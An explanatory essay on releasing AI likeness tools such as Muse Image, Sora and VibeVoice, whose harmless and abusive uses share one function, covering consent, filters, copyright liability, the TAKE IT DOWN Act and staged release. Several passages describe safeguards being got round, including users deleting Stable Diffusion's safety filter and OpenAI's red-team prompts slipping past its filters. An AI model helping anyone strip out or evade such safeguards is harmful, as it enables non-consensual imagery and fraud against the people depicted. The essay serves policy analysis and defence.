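# Releasing generative AI tools whose harmless and abusive uses are the same function

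## How one function serves both play and abuse

Generative AI tools make pictures, sound, video or text from a user's instructions, often combined with a photograph or recording. Many of these tools can alter or imitate the likeness of real people. An image editor puts someone in a new setting or new clothes, a face swapper moves a face onto another body, and a voice cloner imitates a speaker from a recording. Some people use these tools for birthday cards and jokes, while others use the same tools for sexual humiliation, harassment and fraud. Unless someone finds a way to tell the uses apart, a developer who releases the function makes it available to both groups, and a lawmaker who bans it takes it from both.

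In July 2026 Meta launched a function of this kind in Muse Image, its new image generator, and withdrew it three days later. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) lists uses that few people would mind, such as restoring an old family photograph or putting a pet into a famous painting. The announcement, published on 7 July, also said that users of Meta AI, the company's chatbot, could bring other people into a picture by typing the @ sign and the name of a public Instagram account, whose photographs the tool would then use. Meta has since deleted that passage, but MacRumors' *Meta's New AI Image Tool Can Use Your Public Instagram Photos* (2026) preserves it. Meta suggested using the function to make a custom event invitation, a mock-up of a creative project or a "personalized graphic".

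By default, the tool could use pictures from adults' public Instagram accounts. A Meta spokesperson told The Guardian that private accounts and those of under-18s were excluded. Ticong (2026), in *Meta's Muse Image Faces Backlash Over Instagram Consent*, pointed out that the company did not explain how the tool would treat a child who appears in an adult's public post. Adults with public accounts who wanted to opt out had to turn off the switches for posts and reels under "Sharing and reuse" in the Instagram settings. MacRumors warned that some users might not see the switches yet because Meta was still rolling them out. Account holders got no notice when somebody used their pictures, and opting out did not affect images that already existed.

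The feature quickly drew objections. On 9 July SAG-AFTRA, the American union of actors and other media professionals, urged all Instagram users to opt out and called anything short of a "clear and conspicuous opt-in" unacceptable, according to The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026). Meta at first responded that built-in protections should prevent "violent, sexual, or defamatory imagery of real people", according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). On 10 July it scrapped the feature but kept Muse Image itself online. Meta said it had meant to offer a creative tool and give people control over their public content, but the feature had "missed the mark".

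The @-mention is an example of a *shared interface*, one function, called in the same way, that serves both harmless and harmful uses. Somebody planning a surprise party and somebody fixated on a former colleague would both have tagged an account and typed a sentence. Meta's choices about the function were a *release decision*, a developer's choice of whether to make a capability available, to whom, in what form and under what conditions. A *gate* is any condition that stands between a user and a capability, such as a filter, an identity check, a consent check or a licence. The Instagram setting was an unusual gate because it let users through unless the person in the photographs changed it, and that person might never have heard of it.

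### Why "dual use" is too broad

Technology with good and bad uses is usually called "dual use". In law the term is fairly narrow. EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, a summary of the European Union's rules, defines dual-use items as those with both civil and military purposes. Writers on AI use the term more broadly. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a survey of unsolved research questions, applies "dual-use capabilities" to model abilities that serve both legitimate and malicious users. A face swapper and hydrogen peroxide are both dual-use in this broader sense, but they have little in common from a regulator's point of view.

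Hydrogen peroxide is used to bleach hair and to make homemade explosives. The EU's law on such chemicals, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Regulation 2019/1148*, has regulators consider whether a concentration limit would preserve the legitimate uses while making bomb-making much less likely. Hydrogen peroxide has such a limit, which EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2018)209* (2019) put at 12% by weight for the general public and 35% for people with a licence. Sellers must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours, and business customers must sign a statement giving their trade, the amount, the concentration and the intended use. The concentration, the quantity and the buyer all give some indication of how the chemical will be used. The EU's list of dual-use exports also relies on technical specifications, and the European Parliament describes amendments to its control parameters and technical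 definitions.

None of this carries over well to a request to put one person into another person's picture. The request has no equivalent of the 12% limit, which would allow harmless uses while preventing abuse. Quantity helps a little, because an account that makes hundreds of pictures of strangers is more suspicious than one that makes two, but a single picture can be enough to hurt someone. Screening buyers is also difficult, because anyone with a phone can be one.

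Checks on the buyer look promising for some other AI capabilities. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) gives the example of a vaccine researcher and a would-be bioterrorist, who might ask in the same words which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Wybitul proposes that the provider refuse such questions by default and answer users who can show, say, a biosafety certification. No experiment supports the proposal yet, but it gives the provider something to check, because legitimate virologists mostly have employers and credentials. People who want to make birthday cards have no equivalent credential to show.

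### Where the sign of harm lies

With tools that work on people's likenesses, telling play from abuse depends largely on whether there is a sign of harm when the request is made, and on who can see it. The sign may be in the output, in a fact the request leaves out, or in what the user does afterwards.

Some abusive uses can be recognized from the output. Suppose one user uploads a photograph of a woman in a winter coat and asks for the same coat in red, and another uploads the same photograph and asks for a picture of her naked. A tool that carries out the second request is a *nudification tool*, which makes a clothed person appear undressed. If she did not agree, the result is *non-consensual intimate imagery*, a term that covers real and generated intimate pictures of an identifiable person made or shared without that person's consent. (DIGIT reported that when Muse Image came out, the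 British regulator Ofcom was investigating X over such pictures from its chatbot Grok.) Even if the user words the request euphemistically, a filter can check the finished picture for nudity before anyone sees it. The provider cannot tell whether the user is the woman herself, but it can refuse to undress any real person and lose only a small share of the harmless uses. Requests involving swimwear, sheer fabric or life drawing are harder to judge.

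Consent is harder to judge because it is not visible in the picture. Suppose a man uploads a photograph of himself and one of a woman, and asks for a picture of the two of them on a beach with their arms around each other. If she is his wife, who is working abroad and has agreed to it, the picture is harmless. If she is a colleague who has turned him down, he has made something she would find frightening. The requests and the pictures can be identical in both cases. The provider sees both faces and whatever it knows about his account, but it does not know whether she agreed. Asking him achieves little because, as Wybitul argues, context that a system infers from the user's own input is easy to fabricate. Wybitul's remedy, checking the user's credentials, does not help here either, since confirming who he is does not show whether she consented.

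The @-mention gave Meta a better chance to ask for consent than most providers have, because Instagram can reach the owner of a tagged account. Meta could have sent that owner a request and waited for a yes. This would have been a real consent check, though it would not have covered friends or children who appear in the owner's posts. Meta instead treated a default setting as consent. Uploading is the route that remains, and an uploaded photograph doesn't show Meta whom to ask. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026) says the model can combine people, clothing and settings from many reference pictures. A user can therefore still save a stranger's public photograph and try uploading it, and whether that works depends on the filters.

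With voice cloning, the harm can lie entirely in how someone later uses the audio. A student making a short film clones a friend's voice, with permission, and has it say that he has lost his phone and needs some money tonight. A fraudster clones a stranger's voice, has it say the same thing, and plays it over the phone to the stranger's mother. In both cases, the provider has a recording and a sentence. It can ask for proof that the speaker agreed, which would stop a fraudster who works from a stolen clip. But if the student later plays the friend's voice to the friend's mother and keeps the money, the request will have passed every check when the audio was generated, because the fraud happens in a later call that the provider doesn't hear.

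AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* draws a general conclusion from the similar case of phishing, in which fraudulent emails trick people into giving up passwords. It argues that a model that lacks context will both allow harmful requests and refuse innocent ones, so defences belong where attacks reach their targets. For phishing, those defences are email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. The argument is strong for email, which passes through servers that can scan it. It is weaker for a phone call to a parent, where the last defence may be the parent's habit of ringing back.

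Muse Image allowed all of these possibilities, which helps explain why Meta and its critics seemed to be addressing different problems. Meta's protections targeted what a picture shows, though its word "defamatory" doesn't quite fit, because a filter cannot tell from a picture whether the scene took place. SAG-AFTRA was concerned about consent. Ticong worried that a fabricated picture might later pass for a creator's endorsement of a product. Even a perfect nudity filter would not have addressed either concern.

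### Prompt, picture, model and filter

Where the tool runs also affects what a provider can see and what it can do about it. The *prompt* is the user's instruction. The *model* is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer produces by training on many examples. Software converts the prompt and any uploaded picture into numbers, runs them through the model, and converts the result into a new picture. The uploaded picture serves as a reference for that one job, which is different from training the model on it. CMS's *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026), a law firm's note, describes the concerns about Muse Image as concerns about training, but the @-mention supplied photographs as references. Because a model can work from a reference, it can depict somebody who appears nowhere in its training data, so private individuals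 are as exposed to abuse as film stars.

A *filter* is a separate program that checks what goes into the model or what comes out. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a typical arrangement. Before a request reaches the image generator, a language model compares it with the company's rules and may refuse it. A second system, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, then checks the text and uploaded pictures together, because a harmless photograph and an innocent-sounding sentence can combine into a malicious edit. If neither check blocks the request, the generator makes the picture, and the safety model checks it before the user sees it. OpenAI tested the whole system on prompts it had written to break its rules. With the main model, 1.09% of them resulted in a forbidden picture reaching the user, and 0.52% in the sexual category. These rates are low for deliberately hostile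 prompts, but they measure violations of OpenAI's policies, and the beach picture of the unwilling colleague might not violate any policy that a filter could apply.

All of this happens on OpenAI's servers. With *hosted access* like this, people use a model by sending requests to its provider, which can monitor those requests, change the model or its filters, and withdraw the service. Muse Image is also hosted, so Meta could end the @-mention for everybody. Hosting also lets a provider act against users as well as pictures. For example, OpenAI monitors for biological misuse by looking for patterns across conversations, and it suspends some accounts. Hosting does not let the provider control pictures that users have already downloaded.

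A developer that releases a model with *open weights* publishes its parameters, so anyone with a suitable computer can run it privately. Users can leave out any filter the developer supplies, and they can train the model further on material the developer kept out of its training. The developer cannot see users' requests or recall the copies. Meta published the weights of its Llama language models for years but, according to *Life After Llama*, kept those of their successor, Muse Spark, closed. If Meta had published the weights of an image model with the abilities of Muse Image, the outcry of July 2026 could still have led it to shut the link to Instagram, which ran through Meta's own systems. But people with copies of the model would have kept the ability to put a stranger into a picture.

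### Three answers

When harmless and abusive uses share an interface, one response is to release the tool and punish the people who abuse it, on the ground that the wrong lies in their conduct. Another is to release it in stages with *safeguards*, the technical and organisational measures a provider uses to prevent, detect or correct misuse. The most restrictive response is for providers to withhold the function, or for lawmakers to ban it, when its abuse does serious harm and its harmless uses have little value.

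People who hold these views disagree partly about facts: how often a safeguard can recognise abuse when the request looks innocent, whether withholding a tool protects anyone once a similar one can be downloaded, and whether the police and the courts can find an abuser soon enough to help the victim. Lawyers add that a ban is hard to draft, because its definition must cover nudification tools but not ordinary photo editors. No amount of evidence would settle some of the disagreement, because every safeguard makes mistakes, and somebody has to decide how many harmless requests, such as those for birthday cards, it may refuse in order to prevent one person's humiliation.

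## The case for releasing the tool and punishing the abuser

A man who asks for a picture of himself on a beach with a colleague knows whether she agreed to it, but the company that runs the image editor does not. People who would release such tools and punish their abusers conclude that the user, who has this knowledge, should be held responsible. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that making a model nobody can misuse is like "trying to make a computer that can't be used for bad things".

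Free-expression writers focus on the abuser's conduct rather than the tool. Reason's *Minnesota's nudification ban could punish people over parodies and stripped-down selfies* (2026) says the behaviour worth stopping is undressing pictures of other people without their consent and sharing the results to harass or embarrass them. It criticises Minnesota's 2026 ban on nudification services for also covering people who undress a picture of themselves or of somebody who agreed. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is suing to overturn the ban but does not contest the state's interest in stopping people from distributing fake nudes without consent, according to Levy and Ortutay (2026) in *Elon Musk's xAI sues Minnesota*. xAI has a commercial interest in the case, but Masnick (2026), who wants society to shun nudification apps, also thinks the ban is unconstitutional in *The Worst Person You Know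 Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*.

Digital-rights groups add that a rule against a tool affects everyone who uses it. One of them, the US-based Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), opposes the NO FAKES bill, which would give people a property right in computer-generated replicas of themselves. EFF's *NO FAKES Act* (2025) acknowledges that deceptive replicas can do real harm, but notes that replicas in news, commentary and art are often protected speech. The bill would also make suppliers liable for tools whose main purpose is to make unauthorized replicas. EFF objects that someone could force such a tool offline with an unproven allegation, which would hurt people using it for lawful creative work and discourage developers from building new tools. A July 2025 letter to Congress, published by the digital-rights group CDT (2025), urged lawmakers to look first at what existing law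 can do and then fill any gaps narrowly.

Abusers can switch tools. James Strahler of Ohio, the first person convicted under the federal law on fake intimate images, had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone, according to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes*. A refusal from any one of them would have delayed him by only a few minutes. Security researchers have made a similar argument against export controls on intrusion software, which evades or defeats a computer's protections. The strength of this argument for image tools depends on *marginal risk*, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools.

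### What the harmless uses are worth

The strength of this argument depends on the value of the uses it protects. Satire has the most defenders. Masnick cites the American cartoon *South Park*, which showed a fake video of Donald Trump wandering naked through a desert. Political satirist Christopher Kohls is challenging a separate Minnesota law that makes it a crime to use some realistic deepfakes. The Liberty Justice Center (2026), which litigates free-speech cases, has filed a brief supporting him.

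Satire is also a problem for a rule based only on consent. A tool that required permission from the person in the picture would protect the unwilling colleague, but it would also let a president block caricatures of himself.

The documentary *Welcome to Chechnya* (2020) protected gay and lesbian Chechens in hiding by replacing their faces with those of volunteers, so that audiences could follow their expressions without learning who they were. Voice cloning can restore a person's lost voice. In 2024 Jennifer Wexton, a member of Congress whose neurological illness had badly weakened her speech, addressed the House of Representatives in a synthetic copy of her earlier voice.

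Ordinary play is harder to value. One birthday card matters little, and when a tool refuses a request, the user can usually think of another joke. Defenders of release argue that many people enjoy such things, but they offer examples and do not measure what those people would lose without the tool.

Hardly any of this requires a tool that undresses private individuals. Exceptions include an artist working with a consenting model, or someone who wants to see himself in swimming trunks, which Reason says Minnesota's definition could cover. But the examples make a much better case for face swappers, voice cloners and general editors than for an app that only removes clothes. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, said that nudification was not among the AI questions worth debating, because it robs its targets of their dignity.

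### From the video recorder to the image editor

American courts have already had to decide whether a supplier is responsible for what customers do with a useful machine. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984), film studios sued Sony because people were using its home video recorders to copy television programmes. Sony had copied nothing itself, so the studios argued that it was responsible because it had sold the recorders knowing some buyers would use them this way.

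Five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices found that this was not enough. They borrowed a principle from patent law, under which someone may sell an ordinary article of commerce even though some buyers will use it to infringe a patent. The recorder qualified because it was capable of "substantial noninfringing uses". Some copyright holders were content to let viewers tape their programmes, and recording a programme to watch later was fair use even without the owner's consent. Sony did not have to prove that most of its customers behaved lawfully, or build a recorder that separated lawful taping from infringing taping.

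The U.S. Supreme Court's *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios, Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.* (2005) dealt with a supplier that wanted its users to infringe copyright. Grokster gave away file-sharing software, which people used to share copyrighted music and films on an enormous scale. This software, too, had lawful uses, but the justices held unanimously that such uses do not protect a supplier that sets out to promote infringement. Under this theory, called inducement, a copyright owner must show that the supplier intended to bring about infringement, that it distributed a device suitable for the purpose, and that the recipients did infringe. The evidence of intent included Grokster's efforts to attract former users of Napster, an earlier file-sharing service notorious for infringement. Grokster had also made no attempt to filter out infringing files, although the justices added that the lack of a filter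 would not be enough by itself.

In March 2026 the Court further limited suppliers' liability. Cox Communications, an internet provider, had kept serving customers it knew were infringing copyright. The law firm Sterne Kessler explains that this did not make Cox liable. Patently-O's *Knowledge Isn’t Enough* (2026) says that a supplier is now liable for its customers' infringement only if it induces the infringement or provides a service "tailored to infringement".

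If courts applied these rules to fake intimate images, the maker of a general image editor would be safe under *Sony*, because people use the editor to restore old photographs and make party invitations. The maker would also be safe under *Grokster* unless it encouraged abuse, and after *Cox* it would not be liable merely for knowing that particular customers were abusive. The maker of an app advertised to undress any woman in a photograph would probably be liable under *Grokster*, because the advertisement is evidence of intent, the app is suitable for that use, and a victim can prove that a customer used it on her.

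The same app without its advertisements is a harder case to decide. Its owner would say that some customers use it only on pictures of themselves, and a court would have to decide whether that use was substantial or the service was tailored to abuse.

All three are copyright cases, and they do not settle who is responsible for an intimate image. The analogy is weakest where the technology differs. Sony's dealings with a customer ended at the sale, while the provider of a hosted image editor receives every request and makes every picture on its own servers. Cox had a continuing relationship with its subscribers, but it carried their data and did not produce the infringing copies. Money can also repair most copyright losses, but it cannot repair the harm done when a whole school has seen an intimate image of someone.

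Free-speech law has not settled whether the First Amendment right in an AI picture belongs to the technology company or to the person who writes the prompt. Jeff Kosseff raises this question in University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Jeff Kosseff Interviewed by MPR News About Musk Lawsuit Against Minnesota* (2026). If the picture is the user's speech, holding the user responsible for it is natural. A company that claims the picture as its own speech will find it harder to argue that someone else is entirely to blame.

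### Offences for users and duties for hosts

Punishing the abuser requires an offence to charge. Since 6 February 2026 it has been a crime in England and Wales to create a "purported intimate image" of an adult without consent, or to request one. The term covers a fake that looks like a real photograph or film of the person in an intimate state. A defendant who reasonably believed the person consented is not guilty. The offence therefore depends on facts that a court can examine by reading messages and hearing from the people involved, but that an image filter cannot detect. It applies even if the defendant never shows the picture to anyone.

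The American TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, punishes publication instead. The Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* sets out the offence where the victim is an adult. The fake must appear to show an identifiable person in a sexually explicit way, without that person's consent and on a matter of no public concern. The publisher must also have intended or caused harm. The maximum sentence is two years, or three if the victim is a minor. A man who makes a fake nude of his colleague and keeps it to himself has committed an offence in London but has not broken this Act in New York. The difference would matter to a lawyer borrowing from *Grokster*, because a supplier can induce a wrong only if the customer's act is itself a legal wrong.

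Masnick thinks laws aimed at users are also easier to defend in an American court. In 2020 Minnesota's Supreme Court upheld a state law against spreading private sexual images, although it treated the law as a restriction on speech. Prosecutors had to prove that the defendant spread the image intentionally and without consent, and legislators had exempted such things as medical treatment, research and matters of public interest.

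The other half of the TAKE IT DOWN Act applies to hosts. Websites and apps that carry user material must give victims a way to report intimate images. After a valid request, the platform has 48 hours to remove the image and any identical copies it knows of, as JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026) explains. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer regulator, began enforcing this duty on 19 May 2026 and can seek up to $53,088 for each violation. It has sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudification tools, objecting that they appeared to have no process for removal requests. The Act does not forbid the tools.

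Not everyone who wants to punish abusers welcomes this duty. In *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, Miers (2025) calls non-consensual intimate imagery a serious and gendered harm, but describes the Act as "a weapon of mass censorship". EFF worries that the Act will push platforms to monitor online speech, including encrypted messages.

Offences aimed at users also leave gaps. Existing fraud law covers the fraudster with a cloned voice. But neither the English offence nor the American one covers the man with the beach picture, because nobody in it is undressed. Unless he goes on to harass his colleague with it, there may be nothing to charge him with.

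### Whether punishment can reach the abuser

By July 2026 federal prosecutors had charged three people, including Strahler, under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, according to Peter Beck, a reporter at the newsletter Court Watch. Prosecutors in New York charged the other two in May: a 51-year-old from New Jersey whose page on an adult website had at least 2.1 million visits, and a 20-year-old from Texas accused of publishing about 113 albums with at least 50 victims. In June the government seized two domain names that had carried hundreds of thousands of fake sexual images and videos of famous women.

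Critics of this approach can point out that many abusers are anonymous, but investigators have still found some of them. The FBI traced the man from New Jersey by comparing his profile picture on the adult site with driver records, and French police arrested a man in Nice in connection with the two domains. AI Snake Oil argues that hosted access also helps, because an investigator can look back over hundreds of requests from one account, while a filter has to judge each request as it arrives. Someone who runs an open-weights model at home leaves no such record with a provider. Both men were also conspicuous offenders, and Beck doubts that the Act will do as much about the former boyfriend or classmate who makes a few pictures of one person.

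Punishing an anonymous abuser requires identifying him, which creates a tension in the digital-rights case. EFF criticizes the NO FAKES bill partly because it would let people get a user's identity from a court clerk without any proof. The two positions are compatible if a judge orders the identification based on evidence, but the victim then has to wait longer.

The volume of images is a harder problem. Three defendants are very few compared with the hundreds of thousands of images on one operation's sites. Defenders can answer that the traffic is concentrated, so one seizure or the arrest of one prolific uploader removes a great deal, and that the 48-hour rule doesn't require a victim to wait for a prosecutor. This answer works well for copies of a picture that a platform already knows about, but poorly for new pictures, because the abuser can make another in seconds and the victim must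 find and report it. Automatic filters that search for altered versions could handle the volume best, but many in this camp would rather not have them. EFF objects to such filters because they ignore the context that can make a post lawful.

Another objection is that the harm can be complete before anyone reports it. Two days is a long time for a picture to circulate among classmates. Supporters of release can reply that criminal punishment nearly always comes after the injury, and that we punish one offender partly to discourage others. The English offence can also apply before anyone has shared a picture, if the police learn of it.

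Strahler's case is discouraging on this point. Ohio police questioned him two days after a woman reported the messages, and he admitted sending them. They arrested him, and a protection order barred him from contacting her. Three months later, in April 2025, one of her coworkers began receiving the images, and prosecutors say he kept going after another police warning. 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that a judge sentenced him to 15 years in September 2026, about twenty months after that first arrest. The length also reflects his other crimes, including cyberstalking and sexual images of children. He may have been unusually hard to deter, and the sentence may frighten others more than the first arrest frightened him, but it came too late for the women he had targeted.

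Narayanan and Kapoor do not rely on punishment alone. They first treated non-consensual intimate imagery as an exception to their argument, but corrected themselves because a model can avoid making it only by refusing to make any intimate images. They still think that refusal is worthwhile, whereas refusing to write any emails in order to stop phishing would be hard to justify. They also think developers, who profit from the good uses of AI, have a moral duty to bear some of the cost of the bad ones, though they know of no legal way to make developers do so.

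## The case for releasing in stages and under controls

Criminal law punishes abusers after they have done harm, when the tool they used may have been online for months. Supporters of gradual release want the developer to act earlier, while it can still reverse its decision. They agree that the harmless uses are valuable, but they doubt that anyone can predict how much abuse a new image editor or voice cloner will bring. So they would start with a restricted version, watch how people use it, and widen access only if the results are tolerable.

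### From fully closed to fully open

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six positions on release, although people often argue about it as a choice between open and closed. The positions are based on systems that developers had announced since 2018. Solaiman works for Hugging Face, which hosts openly published models. The table lists the positions in order and the control each leaves to the developer. An API (application programming interface) lets other companies' programs send requests to a model.

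| Position | What outsiders get | What the developer can observe | What it can change or undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with chosen samples | Its own staff's use | Everything |
| Gradual or staged | Larger versions or wider access, step by step | Use at the current step, if the model runs on its servers | The next step, and earlier ones if it kept the weights |
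| Hosted | A website or chatbot | Requests and results | The filters, the model and anyone's access |
| Cloud-based or API | A connection for other programs | Requests from each account | The same, plus limits on the number of requests |
| Downloadable | The weights | Very little after the download | Future versions only |
| Fully open | The weights, training data and code | Very little | Future versions only |

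*Staged release* differs from the other positions because access widens over time. OpenAI released its early language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, and anyone can now download it. A developer can also add a gate at most of these positions, but gates work best on hosted models, where the provider can revoke a user's permission. A researcher who has permission to download a model can pass the file on. Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

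Developers lose much of their control once people can download the weights. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured access*, proposed that developers instead let people use a capability without handing over the system. This takes two kinds of control. One restricts use, for instance by refusing requests to undress people in images. The other stops users from getting around the restriction by modifying or reverse-engineering the model. Stable Diffusion lacked the second. Its filter replaced offensive pictures with a blank image, but people running the model on their own computers could delete the filter. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Destructing Models*, cite a Reddit tutorial on doing so in five seconds. GPT-2's staged release doesn't count as structured access under Shevlane's definition, because OpenAI handed over the weights at each stage.

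Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argue against early publication on the grounds that open release cannot be undone. A developer can publish a safer version later but cannot make anyone install it. People usually want updates to ordinary software because the updates protect them, but a safety update to an image generator removes abilities, so the people whose misuse prompted it have the most reason to keep the old version.

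Seger and colleagues were mainly worried about models that might help people make biological weapons or attack infrastructure, and they think open publication has so far done more good than harm. Their point about copies applies equally to a voice cloner. But they advise withholding a model from open publication only where the possible harm is extreme, so anyone who extends their advice to likeness tools has to argue separately that fraud and sexual humiliation are serious enough.

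### Stages for video and voice

Seger and colleagues describe a procedure in which a developer offers progressively larger versions of a model through an API. At each stage, the developer studies how people use the model and adds protections before releasing the next version. If it keeps having to add protections, publishing the weights would be a mistake, because users could remove them. Size is a poor measure of danger for a face swapper, though, because people can use a small one to humiliate somebody too. Developers of likeness tools have tended to release functions in stages instead.

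When OpenAI launched its video generator Sora 2 in September 2025, for example, it limited access to people with invitations. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) says that the company restricted uploads of pictures showing photorealistic people, did not accept video uploads, and blocked videos of real people unless they had opted in. People opted in through a feature called cameo, in which they recorded their own likeness and decided who could use it. The man who wants a beach scene with his colleague would therefore need her consent, because she has to record her likeness and let him use it.

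Six months later OpenAI loosened the rules. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), users could now upload photographs of family and friends after attesting that the people in them had consented. Cameo, by then renamed "characters", still let people revoke access to their likeness and see every video that used it, including other users' drafts. People in uploaded photographs could do neither. OpenAI compensated with stricter filters, but it now relied on the user's word instead of asking the person pictured. The company said it wanted to enable "more creative expression and connection" and published no figures in that post on misuse during the first six months. Staged release is meant to base each expansion on evidence from the previous stage, but without such figures outsiders can't tell whether the evidence justified this one.

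On 25 August 2025 Microsoft openly released VibeVoice-TTS, a model that can generate 90 minutes of conversation between four speakers. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), the project's page, reports that the company then found people using the tool in ways inconsistent with its stated purpose. Microsoft removed the code on 5 September. By then a user had copied the weights of the larger version, and *vibevoice-models*, a collection on Hugging Face, offers them alongside a community copy of the missing code. Microsoft had no obvious legal means of getting the copies back, because it had used the MIT licence, which lets anyone redistribute the material. It could only take down its own download, whereas Meta could switch off the @-mention for everybody.

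Microsoft (2025) was more careful when it released a faster speech model in December 2025. It published the weights but supplied the voices as ready-made encoded files to reduce the risk of deepfakes, and asked anyone who wanted a different voice to contact the team. This keeps much of the benefit of openness without giving users an easy way to add a stranger's voice. It works because a model can read text aloud without being able to imitate a particular person. The harmless and abusive uses of a tool that puts two people into one picture are harder to separate.

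Henderson and colleagues have looked for a control that stays in a model's weights after publication. They trained a small language model to resist retraining for a harmful task. The model remained good at recognising people's professions, while attempts to retrain it to identify gender largely failed. If the method worked on image models, a developer might be able to use it to block undressing. It couldn't block the beach picture of the unwilling colleague, because making that picture is the same task as making one of a happy couple.

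### What the power to withdraw is worth

An invented example shows how much it matters to be able to stop a release. Suppose a tool brings 10 units of benefit in each of two periods. There is a 20% chance that abuse will be severe and do 60 units of harm per period, and an 80% chance that it will do none. Nobody knows which until people have used the tool for one period.

Open release brings 20 in benefits over the two periods. The expected harm from abuse is 20% of 60, or 12, in each period, so the total is 20 − 24 = −4. A hosted release is also worth 10 − 12 = −2 in the first period. The provider then knows how bad the abuse is and withdraws the tool only if the abuse is severe, so the second period is worth 80% of 10, or 8, and the total is 6. Withholding the tool is worth 0.

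If abuse turns out to be mild, open and hosted release both yield 20. If it is severe, open release loses 100 and hosted release loses 50. Hosting is ahead by 10 on average because there is a 20% chance that it avoids a loss of 50 in the second period, but it does not prevent the loss in the first. In *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator, civil society critiques lack of redress*, Field (2026) reported a similar complaint that closing an app does not compensate people for harm that has already spread.

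The example assumes that the provider notices severe abuse, that it acts on it, and that abusers have no substitute. The ranking changes when any of these assumptions fails.

| Case | Open | Hosted | Withheld | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three assumptions hold | −4 | 6 | 0 | Hosted |
| The provider does not notice | −4 | −4 | 0 | Withheld |
| The provider notices but does not act | −4 | −4 | 0 | Withheld |
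| Abusers have an equally good substitute | −4 | −6 | −24 | Open |

A provider that misses the abuse, or sees it and leaves the tool running, gets the same result as one that published the weights. On these numbers, hosting beats withholding only if the provider has more than a 40% chance of both noticing severe abuse and acting on it. A provider with a 60% chance of noticing the abuse and a 60% chance of acting once it notices has a 36% chance of doing both, so withholding would be slightly better.

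It is fairly plausible that a developer would notice its tool being used to make nude images, but much less plausible that it would notice fraud with a cloned voice, because the victim may never learn which tool produced the audio. The argument that a staged release can be reversed is therefore weakest for voice-cloning fraud, which is also the abuse that looks most like playful use.

In the last row, abusers can get an equally good tool elsewhere from the start, while harmless users stay with this one. The expected abuse of 24 now happens whatever the developer does. Withholding the tool loses the benefits and prevents nothing. Hosting comes out slightly behind open release because, when abuse is severe, the provider shuts out its harmless users while the abusers carry on elsewhere. (If the harmless users could switch as easily, the developer's choice would hardly matter.)

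Henderson and colleagues consider this a serious weakness of access controls, which work only if every developer able to build a comparable model agrees to use them. But substitutes are often worse. In the example, hosting remains the best choice unless more than five-sixths of the abuse would continue elsewhere.

How much abuse would continue depends partly on how easy other tools are to use. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) argues that publishing a model isn't enough to make it accessible, because people also need the hardware, the skill and a usable interface. The paper estimates that the graphics processors needed to run Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model cost at least $200,000, although some small models run on a personal computer. It also notes that apps that add a simple interface to an image generator have made it possible for minors to create intimate deepfakes.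 A schoolboy who would never install a model himself might not find another tool if no similar app is easily available, though someone as determined as James Strahler will.

### Who controls the switch

The ability to reverse a release gives a company power over people who have done nothing wrong. Emad Mostaque said that Stability AI had published Stable Diffusion because it trusted people, as opposed to "a centralized, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". Solaiman also treats concentrated power as a main drawback of closed systems. The few firms that can build the most capable models serve the whole world but are mostly in Western countries. Their filters reflect judgements about sex, religion and politics on which cultures differ. A filter that blocks sensitive topics can also stop whole groups of people from depicting themselves.

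A provider can also shut down a tool for its own reasons, as OpenAI did with Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported the decision on 24 March, one day after the date on OpenAI's post about the looser upload rules. The company wanted to narrow its focus, and Sora was using a lot of scarce computing power. It closed the app on 26 April and set 24 September as the closing date for the API, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. People who made harmless videos with Sora had no copy of the tool to keep using.

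Seger and colleagues reply that publishing weights spreads less power than its supporters think. Training a new foundation model cost $10–100 million when they wrote, so a few firms would still decide what gets built. Each firm also decides alone whether to publish. They would rather have public deliberation, elected boards or regulation shape these decisions. This is a good answer to the claim that openness democratises AI as a whole. It is less convincing for image tools, because hobbyists, including satirists and abusers, gain real control when they can adapt an existing model at home and ignore the developer's rules.

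Controlled access also limits outside research. A provider can change a hosted model without notice, so a researcher may be unable to repeat an earlier test, and studying a model's internals requires the weights. Seger and colleagues suggest special research APIs, downloads for vetted groups and independent audits. They also suggest rewarding people who report failures, though a trial at OpenAI drew more than 1,500 submissions and turned up little that its own testers had missed. Because a company that chooses its own examiners may prefer friendly ones, Seger and colleagues propose that an independent body decide who gets access. The loss is smaller for likeness tools, because a researcher testing whether an editor will undress a stranger mostly needs to be able to send it requests.

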